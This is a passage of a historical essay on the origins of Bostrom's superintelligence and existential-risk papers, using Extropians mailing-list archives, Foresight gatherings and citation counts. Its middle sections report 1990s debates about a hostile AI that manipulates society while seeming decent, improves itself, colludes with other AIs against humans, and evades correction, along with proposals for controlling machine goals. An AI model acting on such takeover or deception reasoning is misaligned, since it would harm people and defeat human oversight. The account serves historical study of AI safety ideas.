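Both versions make the same forecast, with the same estimates of the brain's computing power, the same dates for the hardware and the same guess about neuroscience. The draft already includes Moravec's retina calculation, his history of AI budgets, the rewired ferrets and the blind Braille readers. If members of a mailing list supplied any of these, they did so before 10 December 1997.

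The draft's references give no sign that they did. Six of the ten entries are about the brain, including Bostrom's own 1996 manuscript on how the cortex binds perceptions together, and two are works by Moravec. None of the cited authors is among the list regulars Bostrom later named in his history of transhumanism.

When revising the draft, Bostrom cut material drawn from Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who was trying to build artificial brains. De Garis called a superhuman machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He thought the argument over whether to build artilects might end in a big war between "cosmists", who would want to build them, and "terras", who would want to keep AI as it was. Bostrom used the word "artilect" several times in the draft and reported the forecast of war in brackets. In the revised text, he cites de Garis only on computer hardware that evolves,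 which might tolerate errors.

Bostrom was revising the paper for a futures journal, and some of his smaller changes also suit a formal publication. For example, "at least to me" became "at least to the author". He may have thought that readers who had never heard of artilects would find a war between cosmists and terras hard to take seriously. He also had simpler reasons for the cuts, since he had already defined "superintelligence" and didn't need a second word for it, and the war was not evidence for anything in his argument.

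Bostrom was probably not hiding his links with transhumanism. He kept a dismissive remark about "technophobes" in the revised paper, and in 2002 he cited the *Transhumanist FAQ* to explain what he meant by posthumanity. The cuts also do not hide a debt to the lists, because the word and the forecast both came from de Garis.

Bostrom made larger changes to the section on learning. In the draft, he called Hebbian learning "perfectly scaleable" and a major way in which the brain learns. In the revision, he wrote only that it might scale better than backpropagation, and that it would have to be supplemented by at least one other kind of learning. He added three sources on the brain, including a 1997 article in which Quartz and Sejnowski argue that the developing cortex has little built-in structure for particular tasks.

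Several additions read like answers to objections, including a passage on the large brains of whales and dolphins. Bostrom described an experiment in which a dolphin learned to work a device that released fish into both halves of a divided pool. Researchers then moved that dolphin to the other half and put a second one beside the device. The second took as long to work it out as the first had. Bostrom concluded that dolphins have no abstract language, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one failure to communicate.

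Bostrom also corrected an error in his arithmetic. The draft says that if the brain needs ten times more computing power than he estimated, the upper date moves by three years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about three years at 12 months each but five years at 18 months, so the revised text says three to five years. Either Bostrom or a careful reader might have caught the error.

His treatment of danger changed the most. In the draft, he wrote that people disagreed about how feasible it was to "contain" the danger from superior machines. In the revision, he replaced this with the question about programming the machines' motives. He was now considering their motives as well as how to restrain them. The idea may have come from a commenter, but he also discussed a machine's goals in "Predictions from Philosophy?". He revised that essay in October 1997 and September 1998, so it's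 unclear which discussion came first.

Another cut moved the paper further from the Foresight Institute's interests. In the draft's conclusion, Bostrom wrote that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superior intelligence, and most likely to superintelligence, but nothing in the body of the draft supports this. He dropped the sentence and left only a note that we should consider nanotechnology in the longer term.

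### The people Bostrom thanked

In the superintelligence paper, Bostrom thanked everyone who had commented on earlier versions, especially Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey. Finney programmed encryption software, and Feynman and McCluskey also worked with computers. At least three of the five belonged to the circle around the Extropians list, since Bostrom's history of transhumanism names Finney, Hanson and Sandberg among its regulars.

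Bostrom named no philosophers in the acknowledgements, although he was a doctoral student in a philosophy department. This is good evidence that he took the paper to the list's circle for criticism, but not that the argument began there, since people can make very helpful suggestions about a paper whose main ideas are already in place. The acknowledgements are undated and now appear below a postscript from 2008, so some of the five people he thanked may have helped with a later version.

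The acknowledgements do not point clearly to the Bay Area either. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as "centered in California", but Sandberg was in Sweden. Hanson was at Berkeley in 1998, but most of the web addresses Bostrom gave for his work in the later existential-risks paper were at George Mason University in Virginia.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked thirteen people by name for comments and six more for discussions. The thirteen included people from several fields:

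- Robert Freitas and Mark Gubrud had written about the dangers of nanotechnology, and Bostrom cited them both.
- Brian Atkins had helped found the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others set up in 2000 to work towards a safe superhuman AI.
- John Leslie was the philosopher whose book on human extinction Bostrom had used so heavily.
- Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, had written a paper with Bostrom, and Ken Olum was a physicist at Tufts University.

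Hanson was the only one of the original five whom Bostrom thanked again, and by then he was a list regular and an academic. Amara Angelica, another of the thirteen, also used the list. She posted *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs* (Angelica, 2002), a news item about a Foresight gathering, a month after Bostrom's paper came out, so the post doesn't show that she had read his draft on the list.

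Bostrom thanked six people for discussions, including the philosophers Keith DeRose, a colleague at Yale, and Peter Singer, who taught ethics at Princeton. They may have discussed only one argument with him and never seen the paper, whereas Leslie had commented on it. Bostrom also thanked "several anonymous referees", which supports the Oxford repository's statement that the paper was peer reviewed.

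Bill Joy, the computer scientist and Sun Microsystems co-founder, is in the same group of six. In April 2000 he published an article in *Wired* about the dangers of new technology. Bostrom noted that the controversy over it had drawn attention to some of the risks in Bostrom's own paper. A notice that an Extropians list member passed on in Grigg (2000) advertised Joy as a participant in the following month's gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute. Bostrom did not say where he and Joy had talked.

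### The talk in Palo Alto

Foresight held these gatherings for its Senior Associates, who helped to fund it. Some people on the mailing list attended, but the gatherings were not open to everyone on it. Grigg complained to the list that he missed all the fun by being poor and living in Alaska. According to Foresight Institute (2000), earlier participants included David Brin, Eric Drexler, Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge. Bostrom cited all five in the 2002 paper, across eight references. He could have read their work without going to Palo Alto, but an audience there would have known it.

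A year before Bostrom spoke, Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) listed a session by Peter Voss called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". Voss asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and likely to arrive within 5 to 30 years. Such a machine could redesign itself better than people could, making itself more intelligent and rewriting its main goals. Bostrom had raised similar questions in "Predictions from Philosophy?", so he did not need to get them from Voss.

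Bostrom spoke at the gathering of 20–22 April 2001, in a special interest group (SIG) meeting outside the main programme. In the main programme, speakers called "provocateurs" opened sessions in four tracks, participants discussed the topics in groups of up to ten, and each track then combined its groups' conclusions. The schedule (Foresight Institute, 2001) lists three one-hour SIG meetings but no speakers for them. Two were late-night sessions under the name SingularityWatch, and the Singularity Institute held the third at 5:15 on Saturday afternoon.

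The talk was called *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong*, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015). Bostrom therefore had his four classes of existential risk before he put the paper online, so people who first read it there cannot have suggested them.

The audience was probably sympathetic. Foresight Institute's *Special Interest Group (SIG) Meetings* (2002) describes a session planned for the following year on why people outside Foresight were hostile to discussing nanotechnology's effects. Bostrom would not have had to persuade this audience that self-replicating robots were worth worrying about. Its members may have known enough to correct technical mistakes, but were less likely to challenge the idea that nanotechnology was the greatest danger.

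On 12 May, about three weeks after the talk, Bostrom told the Extropians list that he had a "presentable version" of the paper. He linked to a web page and a Word file, and added a "spoiler-warning" for anyone planning to hear him give the paper again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. He asked for comments in a notice on Foresight's website, where he suggested that the paper might become a Foresight white paper, but not in his message to the list. The notice is undated, but it ends with almost the same remark about the Word file as the list message, so he probably wrote the two at about the same time.

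He kept revising the paper for months. In the abstract he sent to the list, he named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence as dangers. In the published version, he mentions "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" before those two, perhaps because he now expected readers who were new to the subject. He also removed a phrase about planning so as to "maximize the probability of a favorable outcome". That phrase is very close to Maxipok, so he had the idea behind the rule by May 2001, whether or not he had named it. In a note on defence spending, he wrote that the passage dated from before the 11 September attacks and that American priorities had since moved in the direction he recommended. The paper came out in March 2002.

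### Counting the references

The 2002 paper has 104 references, and we can put each in only one class. The first class is Bostrom's own works, including those he co-wrote. The second is works by other people who, according to other evidence, were on the Extropians list. We can sort the rest by subject.

| Class | Entries |
|---|---|
| Psychology, economics and research on risk | 24 |
| Bostrom's own work | 15 |
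| Physics, astronomy and biology | 15 |
| Nanotechnology | 12 |
| Hanson (8), Alexander Chislenko (1) and Yudkowsky (1) | 10 |
| Journalism, fiction, memoirs and other works | 10 |
| Philosophy by other people | 9 |
| AI, uploading and cryonics by other people | 9 |

A few entries could go in other categories. For example, a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman counts as philosophy here, and a paper by Freitas on self-reproducing space probes counts as astronomy. The figure of ten for list members is a minimum, because some of the nanotechnology and AI writers may also have posted to the list.

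List members and other philosophers have almost the same number of entries. But ten of Bostrom's fifteen works are about probability, cosmology or the simulation argument, which was his academic subject. Adding these to philosophy gives it nineteen entries, nearly twice as many as the list members have. The raw counts can therefore support either account of the paper's origin, depending on how we classify Bostrom's own work.

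The references also give too much weight to minor points. Sixteen of them are for the short discussion of bias in judging risk, where Bostrom cites studies of drivers, sociologists and people with depression. He concluded that the evidence was ambiguous, so removing these works would have little effect on the paper's argument.

We get a better measure by counting how often he cites each work in the text, notes and appendix. When several works share one set of brackets, each counts once.

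| Author | Entries | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 15 | 24 |
| Hanson | 8 | 8 |
| Drexler | 3 | 8 |
| Leslie | 2 | 7 |
| Moravec | 3 | 5 |
| Carter | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky | 1 | 2 |

Hanson has four times as many entries as Leslie, but Bostrom cites each of Hanson's works only once. He cites Leslie's *The End of the World* six times, five times with a page or chapter. He also cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation* six times, and he cites nothing by anyone else more often than these two books. This suggests that he wrote with both close at hand.

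Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how much Bostrom drew on each work, because a single citation can cover anything from a figure to a whole argument. One of his six citations of Leslie's book is for the amount of plutonium in the world. He cites Hanson's essay on the Great Filter once, but takes the main idea of the section on alien civilizations from it. A fair comparison has to consider what he used each work for.

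### Which sources support which risks

The nanotechnology passages draw most on Foresight. Bostrom cited seven works on nanotechnology for his first and sixth bangs, the deliberate and accidental misuse of self-replicating robots, and five of the seven were on Foresight's website. The claim that rival states would have strong reasons to build up nanotechnological weapons and strike first comes from a paper Gubrud gave at a Foresight conference. The term "active shield", for a worldwide defence against the robots, comes from Drexler's book. Bostrom's highest-ranked bang therefore has a clear source in a Bay Area organization, but he took it from books and conference papers and cited no mailing-list messages.

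Bostrom used different sources for other bangs. For engineered viruses, he relied on a *New Scientist* report about the Australian mousepox research, published only three months before his talk, and on the researchers' own article. For physics disasters, he cited physicists. For the simulation argument, he cited his own working paper and two books by Moravec on future computing power.

The transhumanist sources matter most for outcomes that humanity survives, because Leslie's book contains little about them. Bostrom introduced the egoistic upload with the words "Suppose uploads come before human-level artificial intelligence". One of his sources for uploading was Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* on what would happen if uploads came first. Bostrom very likely took this order of events from Hanson, since it is an unusual starting point. He may have added the single mind that takes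 over the world himself, since he gave no source for that part. He also gave no sources for the other named shrieks, flawed superintelligence and a repressive world government.

The evolutionary whimper also depends on web essays by people from the list. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons", Hanson argued that competing colonists might use up the resources of space in a race. To support his claim that such a process could be hard to stop, Bostrom cited an essay that Chislenko had put on his own web page. For the full argument, Bostrom referred readers to his own unfinished companion paper. In a 2004 message quoted in Michael Wilson's reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, he described it as a half-written essay that had been "lying around since 2001".

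The section on the probability of disaster is more academic. Leaving aside the discussion of bias, Bostrom cited fifteen works for his indirect arguments. Seven were his own, two each were by Leslie, Carter and Hanson, one was by Brin, and one was a book by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. He cited Leslie, not Carter, for the Doomsday argument, and used Carter's papers in the passage on the Great Filter to discuss what we can infer from the history of life about improbable steps in evolution. This section also mixed its sources, citing Hanson's unpublished essays alongside work by established philosophers and physicists.

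Bostrom gave no source for Maxipok and presented "differential technological development" as his own term. The lack of citations is consistent with his having invented both, but he could also have picked up the underlying ideas in conversation and forgotten where.

### The debt to Yudkowsky

In the short passage on badly programmed superintelligence, Bostrom cites eight works. He cites seven of them for the general idea of creating a superintelligence: three by Moravec, one by Vinge, one by Kurzweil, his own 1997 paper, and a discussion of Vinge's ideas by Hanson and others in *Extropy Online*. For the danger itself, which he illustrates with the giant calculator, he cites only Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001).

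Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI researcher with no university post. The Singularity Institute put his document on its website, and the version number suggests that he had not finished it. Subscribers to the Extropians list knew him well enough that in 2000 Grigg could ask people going to the Foresight gathering, "like Eliezer", to report back. Bostrom cited the document on how a superintelligence could go wrong, and again in his appendix, where a "friendly superintelligence" that might protect us is one form that a singleton could take.

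A change in Bostrom's views makes his debt to Yudkowsky more plausible. "Predictions from Philosophy?" had recommended the kind of ultimate goal that the calculator has. Bostrom later presented such a goal as dangerous, and Yudkowsky is the only author he cited on why. The two also had chances to exchange ideas, since Yudkowsky's colleague Atkins commented on the paper and the Singularity Institute held a meeting at the gathering where Bostrom gave his talk.

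However, Bostrom cited *Friendly AI 0.9* "for further analysis", a phrase a writer might use for either a source or a work that reached the same conclusion independently. He had been thinking about the goals of superintelligent machines since 1997 and could have noticed the flaw in his earlier proposal himself. If a draft of his talk from before he read Yudkowsky's document already included the calculator, the case that he got the idea from Yudkowsky would be much weaker.

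Later memories of a similar example do not settle the matter. Bostrom later popularized the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that destroys everything because its only goal is to make paperclips. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky have each said they may have originated it. The 2002 paper does not mention paperclips, and neither man mentions the calculator in the recollections Mindplex reports.

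## What the mailing-list archives show

On 3 September 1996, Dan Clemmensen warned the Extropians list that a self-improving AI would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it actively wanted to preserve us. Bostrom was taking part in the same conversation, more than five years before he published his example of the giant calculator. The message is a plausible source for that example, but its date alone doesn't prove the connection. To show that a paper drew on the list, we need evidence that the idea appeared there first, that Bostrom read it there, and that he took it from there rather than from a book or his own thinking.

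### What survives

The public archive of the Extropians list begins in the summer of 1996. That July, More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* that the list had moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and that posts were now being archived. Earlier discussions were private by agreement, so nobody can publish them without asking everyone who took part. Bostrom was posting by August 1996, but we can't tell whether he had been reading the list before then. If he hadn't, the earlier discussions could have influenced him only through what other members remembered.

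Wei Dai, one of the original subscribers, hosts an index of the old archive, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The list later ran into technical trouble and started again on a new platform, leaving a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. The gap begins some time after April 2002. "Existential Risks" had appeared in its journal that March, so we have little chance of learning how subscribers discussed the published version. (The old archive also preserved a racist email from 1996, for which Bostrom apologized in 2023.)

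Some dates in the archives are wrong. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, covers 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were wrong. Several of Bostrom's 1996 messages are also missing the line that names the sender. We know they are his because he signed them, and because people who replied quoted his LSE address.

Discussions on other lists are harder to follow. In October 2000, Bostrom joined a discussion of alien civilizations that had spilled over from >Htech, another transhumanist list. Robert Bradbury thought he was replying to Bostrom, but the messages had been forwarded so many times that he wasn't sure. Bostrom answered him on the Extropians list. By 2006 there were enough lists that Yudkowsky (2006) sent one notice, *Two draft papers*, to eight addresses, including the World Transhumanist Association's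 list and SL4, a list for discussing the most extreme future technologies. We know of no discussion on SL4 of Bostrom's four papers.

### The 1996 argument about a hostile AI

Clemmensen's warning came in a thread called "Thinking about the future". More had argued there on 26 August that superintelligence might arrive before good robots. The machines would then exist in the computer networks people depend on, and could extort a great deal from us if they wanted to. He therefore thought researchers should pay attention to the values and motives they built into the machines.

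Sandberg agreed, but thought values might be hard to write in code. He preferred the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea of raising an AI rather like a human child. Hanson objected that More was attributing too much to values and too little to social institutions. Bostrom asked whether Hanson meant that a malicious AI would leave us alone because harming us was illegal, and Hanson said yes. In the worst case, he said, people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and might kill its kin as well.

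On 3 September, Bostrom explained why he did not find this reassuring. He wrote that people could switch off a moderately clever AI in a laboratory, but transhumanists were talking about a machine a million times faster than any human brain. In a few years it might learn enough psychology and sociology to steer a whole society with suggestions that seemed reasonable, while seeming decent the whole time. The closer society already was to disaster, the less steering the machine would need. He mentioned a small incident that might set the United States and China against each other, and a deadly virus produced accidentally in a medical experiment. (In 2002 he would have a close example of the second, the Australian mousepox virus.) He concluded that if the world's only full-blown AI were malicious, it could probably "annihilate humanity within decades".

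Hanson accepted that a hostile AI far ahead of everyone else would have us at its mercy, as would one person with sole control of nanotechnology or nuclear weapons. But he did not expect any AI to get that far ahead, and he thought that AIs could police each other.

Clemmensen thought Bostrom had underestimated the danger. He argued that an AI could add computing power and use its growing intelligence to find further improvements, so a hostile one would need weeks rather than decades. In this message he described the destruction of humanity as a likely side effect. He hoped that a superintelligence would develop a morality that included preserving people, and wondered how transhumanists could help bring that about. Forste, another subscriber, advised studying the later works of the economist Friedrich Hayek carefully.

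Forste (1996) gave a more substantial reply in *Thinking about the future*. He accepted that a superintelligence could destroy civilization if that was its main aim, but he expected it to have many projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation. He thought its other values would therefore outweigh any desire for destruction, much as people's desires for money and sex usually outweigh bloodlust. He admitted that he might be "an ostrich about this" and asked for counterarguments.

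Clemmensen had already supplied one. By Forste's reasoning, we are safe only while we are useful, and a machine that can do everything for itself does not need our cooperation. The reasoning also assumes that the machine has many values, but the giant calculator of 2002 has only one goal and does not need people to reach it.

On 4 September, Bostrom answered Hanson's point about policing. He attributed to Clemmensen the view that an AI could improve its own design, use its greater intelligence to improve it again, and so progress faster and faster. With access to a nanotechnology laboratory, it might win before anyone else knew a contest had begun. Even if progress was slow and there were many AIs, the later ones might inherit the first one's values and agree among themselves to get rid of humans.

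He then suggested three things that could make the first AI bad. Its makers might program it wrongly, or a bad group might build it for military or commercial purposes. The third possibility was that very intelligent beings might converge on the same values and see that annihilating humans was for the best. In the last case, he wondered in brackets, "we should perhaps let it happen?"

### From the thread to the papers

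"Predictions from Philosophy?" went online seven months later, and its questions about controlling a superintelligence closely follow the thread. In the thread, More had raised the problem of what values to build into the machine, and Bostrom had asked whether the machine could defeat a society determined to take precautions. Hanson had proposed that AIs keep each other in check, and Bostrom asks in the essay whether one superintelligence could control another. Bostrom later revised the essay, so we can't be certain that the first version included all these questions, but the thread predates every version.

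This is the closest match between the list and any of the four papers. Bostrom had argued in the thread himself, and the question about policing very probably came from Hanson. But Bostrom supplied many of the arguments, so the list was partly a place where he worked out his own ideas against opposition.

Two of the causes Bostrom gave for a bad AI reappear in "Existential Risks". The first, misprogramming, causes both the superintelligence bang and the flawed-superintelligence shriek. The second, a bad group, resembles the group behind the repressive-world-government shriek. Bostrom gave no sources for these two shrieks, perhaps because he had been thinking about them since 1996.

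Clemmensen's warning about a side effect appeared on the list first, and Bostrom almost certainly read it, since he discussed Clemmensen's view of self-improvement the next day. But he probably didn't take it seriously, because "Predictions from Philosophy?" recommends problem-solving as a machine's ultimate goal. When he described the danger in 2002, he cited Yudkowsky. He may have remembered Clemmensen's message too, but there is no evidence that he did.

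The evidence is much better for the Great Filter. On 23 August 1996, Bostrom and Hanson were discussing on the list what we should do if the filter lies ahead of us. Hanson had suggested that such a warning might persuade us to take more care of our ecosystems. Bostrom doubted this would help, because if we could find a solution and persuade people to adopt it, some of the millions of civilizations like ours should have found it too. Hanson replied that it depended on how large the remaining filter was, and conceded there might not be much we could do. Bostrom could have found Hanson's essay without the list, but he debated its consequences with Hanson there eight months before he used it in "Predictions from Philosophy?".

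### The superintelligence paper on the list

In August 1997, during a discussion of why transhumanists expect such a strange future, someone asked whether any smart person understood the arguments and still disagreed. Bostrom replied that he couldn't think of any. On 5 October, in *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) told the list that he was working on a paper on superintelligence, which would set out part of the case for that future. He wanted to explain why most of them (he left out a word, evidently "us") thought superintelligence might well arrive within 30 or 40 years, even without nanotechnology, and then to discuss whether we can guess what it would do and whether we could control it.

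The message is direct evidence that "How Long Before Superintelligence?" began as a defence of something Bostrom and many list members already believed. It contains none of the estimates of the brain's computing power that the defence depends on. Bostrom completed only half of the plan. Version 1.1, nine weeks later, makes the case for the forecast but has almost nothing on prediction and control.

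The rest of the message is a thought experiment. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation, one simple step at a time. If intelligence is a kind of computation, a person who followed the right program fast enough would be a superintelligence, whether or not they understood what they were doing. Bostrom argued that dogs could do the same. He imagined training twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, uploading their brains to an enormous computer, and letting them run through the program step by step. Whenever a bored dog made a mistake, the other nineteen would outvote it and it would get a virtual electric shock.

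Bostrom guessed that the program could be short, perhaps a simple network design and some combination of backpropagation, Hebbian learning and one other rule. He made much the same guess in the paper, though by then he favoured backpropagation much less. He ended the message by predicting what joke Sandberg would make about the dogs, which suggests that some of these correspondents knew each other's thinking well.

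We know of no message that announced version 1.1 in December 1997 or the revised text in October 1998, and so of no public objections to either. This is a little surprising, because in March 1998 Bostrom advertised an article by Moravec in the new *Journal of Transhumanism* and invited readers to forward the notice to other lists. He may have sent his own drafts straight to Finney, Hanson and the others he later thanked. Moravec's article, which predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, had reached the journal in December 1997, the same month as version 1.1. Bostrom edited the journal, so his connection with Moravec's work did not depend on the list.

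### The Transhumanist FAQ

The draft FAQ entry that Bostrom posted on 4 August 1998 helps to date his changes to the superintelligence paper. The entry leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so he had added that point to his definition by then. It does not exclude companies or the scientific community, so he may have added that exclusion later.

Bostrom is less restrained in the entry than in the paper. He wrote that the "big question" was how to maximize the chances that superintelligence would benefit humans rather than harm them. He wanted philosophers, economists, military strategists, politicians and even science-fiction writers to work on it, and said it might be the most important task our species will ever face. The question is an early, narrower form of the idea behind Maxipok, written almost three years before he announced the existential-risks paper.

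Two memorable lines in the entry came from earlier published work. Bostrom called superintelligence the last invention that humans will ever need to make, which the mathematician I. J. Good had said of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. He also wrote that speeding up a dog's brain, however much, would not produce the equivalent of a human one. Vinge had used the same example in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of fast dog life would add up to any human insight. Someone who saw these lines only in the archive could easily assume that the ideas originated on the list.

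The World Transhumanist Association published version 2.1 of the FAQ in 2003 (Bostrom, 2003). More than fifty people commented on drafts, so it is hard to separate Bostrom's wording from theirs. The August 1998 entry is better evidence of his own views because he signed it.

### The debate with Vinge

In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued on the list for two weeks about Vinge's "singularity", the point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future very hard for us to understand. Hanson organized the discussion, passed on Vinge's replies and put fifteen of the messages on his web page.

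Finney questioned the popular comparison of people after the singularity to insects trying to understand humans. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it avoids us as it avoids any large animal, and this works well enough. He thought we might predict some simple things about posthumans in the same way.

Hanson concentrated on Vinge's suggestion that computers would speed up progress because they could run simulations faster than our brains can. He replied that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains stayed at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on economic growth. Finney suggested that computers might not make much difference until they passed some threshold, perhaps when their total power exceeded that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even then, if computing power kept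 growing at its current rate, the result might be a doubling time of about two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Participants argued seriously, offered evidence and counterexamples, and sometimes conceded points, but they had trouble keeping to one subject. Hanson complained that singularity discussions soon turned into lists of possibilities, none of which got enough criticism. He had tried to prevent this by sticking to Vinge's version. He gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle," after Vinge answered that he had never meant to specify what would follow superhuman intelligence and ranked several very different scenarios by likelihood. Vinge ranked first a very sudden change that began in networks of small devices, and second no singularity at all, because software becomes too complex to manage.

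Hanson had set aside a scenario of Bostrom's involving nanotechnology and uploads because he thought Vinge rejected it. Vinge said that he did not. He liked that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, though he thought that simply running uploads faster would produce only a weak form of superhumanity. So Bostrom had some version of an upload scenario by 1998, and he returned to the subject in 2002 with the "shriek" in which one upload takes over the world. Hanson's objections may also have contributed to Bostrom's greater caution about runaway improvement in "When Machines Outsmart Humans", written the following year, but the possibility of diminishing returns is not an unusual idea.

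Damien Sullivan's message of 13 September is the most likely case of a list discussion changing "How Long Before Superintelligence?". Sullivan argued that companies were already superhuman intelligences, because they produce things no single person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel, and because a chief executive's decisions depend on more information processing than any one brain could manage. Bostrom was following the discussion closely enough to exchange messages with Vinge, and he revised the paper six weeks later. The revised definition excludes companies and the scientific community, an exclusion the August FAQ entry lacked.

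The timing and the fit support the connection but don't prove it. Vinge had mentioned corporations himself, and Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, which several participants knew, treats humanity and its machines as a single superorganism. Bostrom could also have left the point out to keep the FAQ entry short.

### A moral system for a superintelligence

By December 1998, Bostrom was arguing for human survival against Yudkowsky, who then believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence should be able to understand morality, but saw no reason to assume it would care. Bostrom (1998) therefore proposed defining a moral system that places great value on our survival and our gradual development into posthumans, and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought the superintelligence would be clever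 enough to see how we had meant the system to apply in particular cases.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if we got it wrong, and Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine with too rigid a definition of "human", which might keep people alive for billions of years and never let them upload or even relieve their boredom. Bostrom thought safeguards could make this unlikely, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by a democratic vote.

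The safeguard is sensible but incomplete. A vote can correct the machine only if the machine still obeys votes, so its makers must get at least that part of its motivation right at the start. They must also specify who may vote, which again raises Yudkowsky's question about how to define "human".

Yudkowsky compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to climb on before it gathered speed and get into the driver's seat. When Yudkowsky objected that it would be immoral to ensure that the machines were kind to humans, Bostrom answered that we should do it even if it was slightly immoral, because we want to survive. He argued that the universe has enough resources to spare some for people who refuse to upload. He added that if human life turned out to have great moral value after all, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds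 of times worse than what Hitler did.

Bostrom's view had changed a great deal since 1996, when he wondered whether we should let a superintelligence annihilate us if it had discovered that this was for the best. None of the four papers records the change. In the revised superintelligence paper, six weeks before this exchange, he had not taken a side on whether programmers could make a machine's motives safe, but on the list he took a side and sketched a method. "Existential Risks" discusses the danger most of the four papers, but it does not include the method.

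Bostrom also told Yudkowsky that he hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence, the subject he had postponed from the 1997 paper. There is no sign that he wrote it that winter. The closest published work is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from more than four years later, in which Bostrom (2003) argued that machines far beyond human ability raise quite different moral problems from existing computer systems.

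By spring 2001, Yudkowsky was asking the list to comment on *Friendly AI*, his proposal for building a machine that would be good for people. He had come much closer to the position Bostrom had defended in 1998. Bostrom cited *Friendly AI* in 2002, but he may also have influenced Yudkowsky.

### Existential risks on the list

Subscribers were comparing ways the world might end well before Bostrom spoke in Palo Alto. In January 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that the two most probable were "grey goo" and a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. Billy Brown replied that the Foresight people took grey goo seriously and had put a good bit of thought into avoiding it. Yudkowsky's pair closely resembles the top two "bangs" on Bostrom's 2002 list, but Bostrom could also draw on Drexler, Leslie and the Foresight papers.

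Bostrom also brought some academic ideas to the list. In August 1998, he discussed Leslie's *The End of the World* there. When another subscriber suggested that we might be halfway through the organic human race, even if many superintelligences came later, Bostrom asked what was so relevant about being organic, which raises the Doomsday argument's problem of whom to count. Two years later, in the thread from >Htech, he referred readers to his doctoral thesis.

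The best record of subscribers commenting on one of Bostrom's drafts is for an essay outside the core group. In August 2000, he asked for suggestions on his entry for a competition in *The Economist*, which he planned to submit that Sunday. *The World in 2050* (Bostrom, 2000) presents an imaginary panel in 2050 whose world has survived by keeping nanotechnology out of irresponsible hands. Adrian Tymes apologized for not looking at the draft sooner, explaining that he had been busy with his own entry.

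Finney sent his comments on the Monday, a day after the essay was due to be sent off. He liked it but was uncomfortable with universal surveillance as the explanation for why nobody had destroyed the world. Bostrom replied within about two hours that the major powers in his story were also willing to enforce the laws against spreading the technology, and he challenged Finney to name a technical solution to grey goo without serious complications. Bostrom had already uploaded a final version, in which he had made one character more consistently conservative, but he did not change the surveillance.

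"Existential Risks" returns to the idea of a coalition that monitors nanotechnology and is prepared to use force. Bostrom had tried out this part of his most troubling policy advice on the list by August 2000, and met an objection. In the 2002 paper he recognized that surveillance could help a bad regime hold power forever. He may have had Finney's complaint in mind, but the danger was already familiar from Orwell. The list's index for August 2000 has no subject line about the postscript he added to the superintelligence paper on the 28th of that month.

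The new term appeared on the list before the paper did. On 30 April 2001, just over a week after the talk, Yudkowsky referred to planetary risks as "what Nick Bostrom calls 'existential' risks" and asked whether the paper was out yet. He was arguing with Eugene Leitl, who thought building a powerful, fast-growing AI was a monumentally bad idea whatever its goals, and wanted people to wait until they were ready.

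Yudkowsky replied that we cannot eliminate existential risk and should try to minimize it. In his example, giving up dangerous technologies has a 1% chance of removing all risk and a 99% chance of causing the work to continue in secret, with a 60% risk. The total risk is then 59.4%, so a course with a definite 20% risk would be better. He also argued that friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, because success with AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than the reverse.

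"Existential Risks" makes nearly the same argument about the order of the two technologies. Yudkowsky had argued this strongly on the list since at least early 2001, when he wrote that humanity would survive only if AI came first, if friendly AI was possible, and if the first group to build an AI succeeded in making it friendly. But Bostrom may have used the argument in his April talk, before Yudkowsky's reply to Leitl, and Moravec had suggested in *Mind Children* that we might need to hurry towards AI to deal with other dangers. The argument appeared on the list before it appeared in the paper, but we can't tell whom Bostrom got it from. Bostrom could also have read Leitl's case for waiting on the list, but he did not answer it in the published paper.

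Bostrom announced the paper on 12 May, and we know of no direct reply. The people he later thanked for comments must have sent them privately or talked to him. The paper still found readers. On 25 February 2002, in a thread on the top ten ways the world will end, Finney tried to rank the most likely causes of human extinction and mentioned Bill Joy's trio of biotechnology, nanotechnology and runaway AI. Atkins recommended Bostrom's paper as "one of the more definitive works in this area". The journal didn't publish it until a few days later, so he was recommending the web version. We know of no announcement of the published paper that March.

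### Where the correspondents lived

The main people in these exchanges were spread over three continents.

| Correspondent | Place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | London, then New Haven | LSE address until 2000, then Yale |
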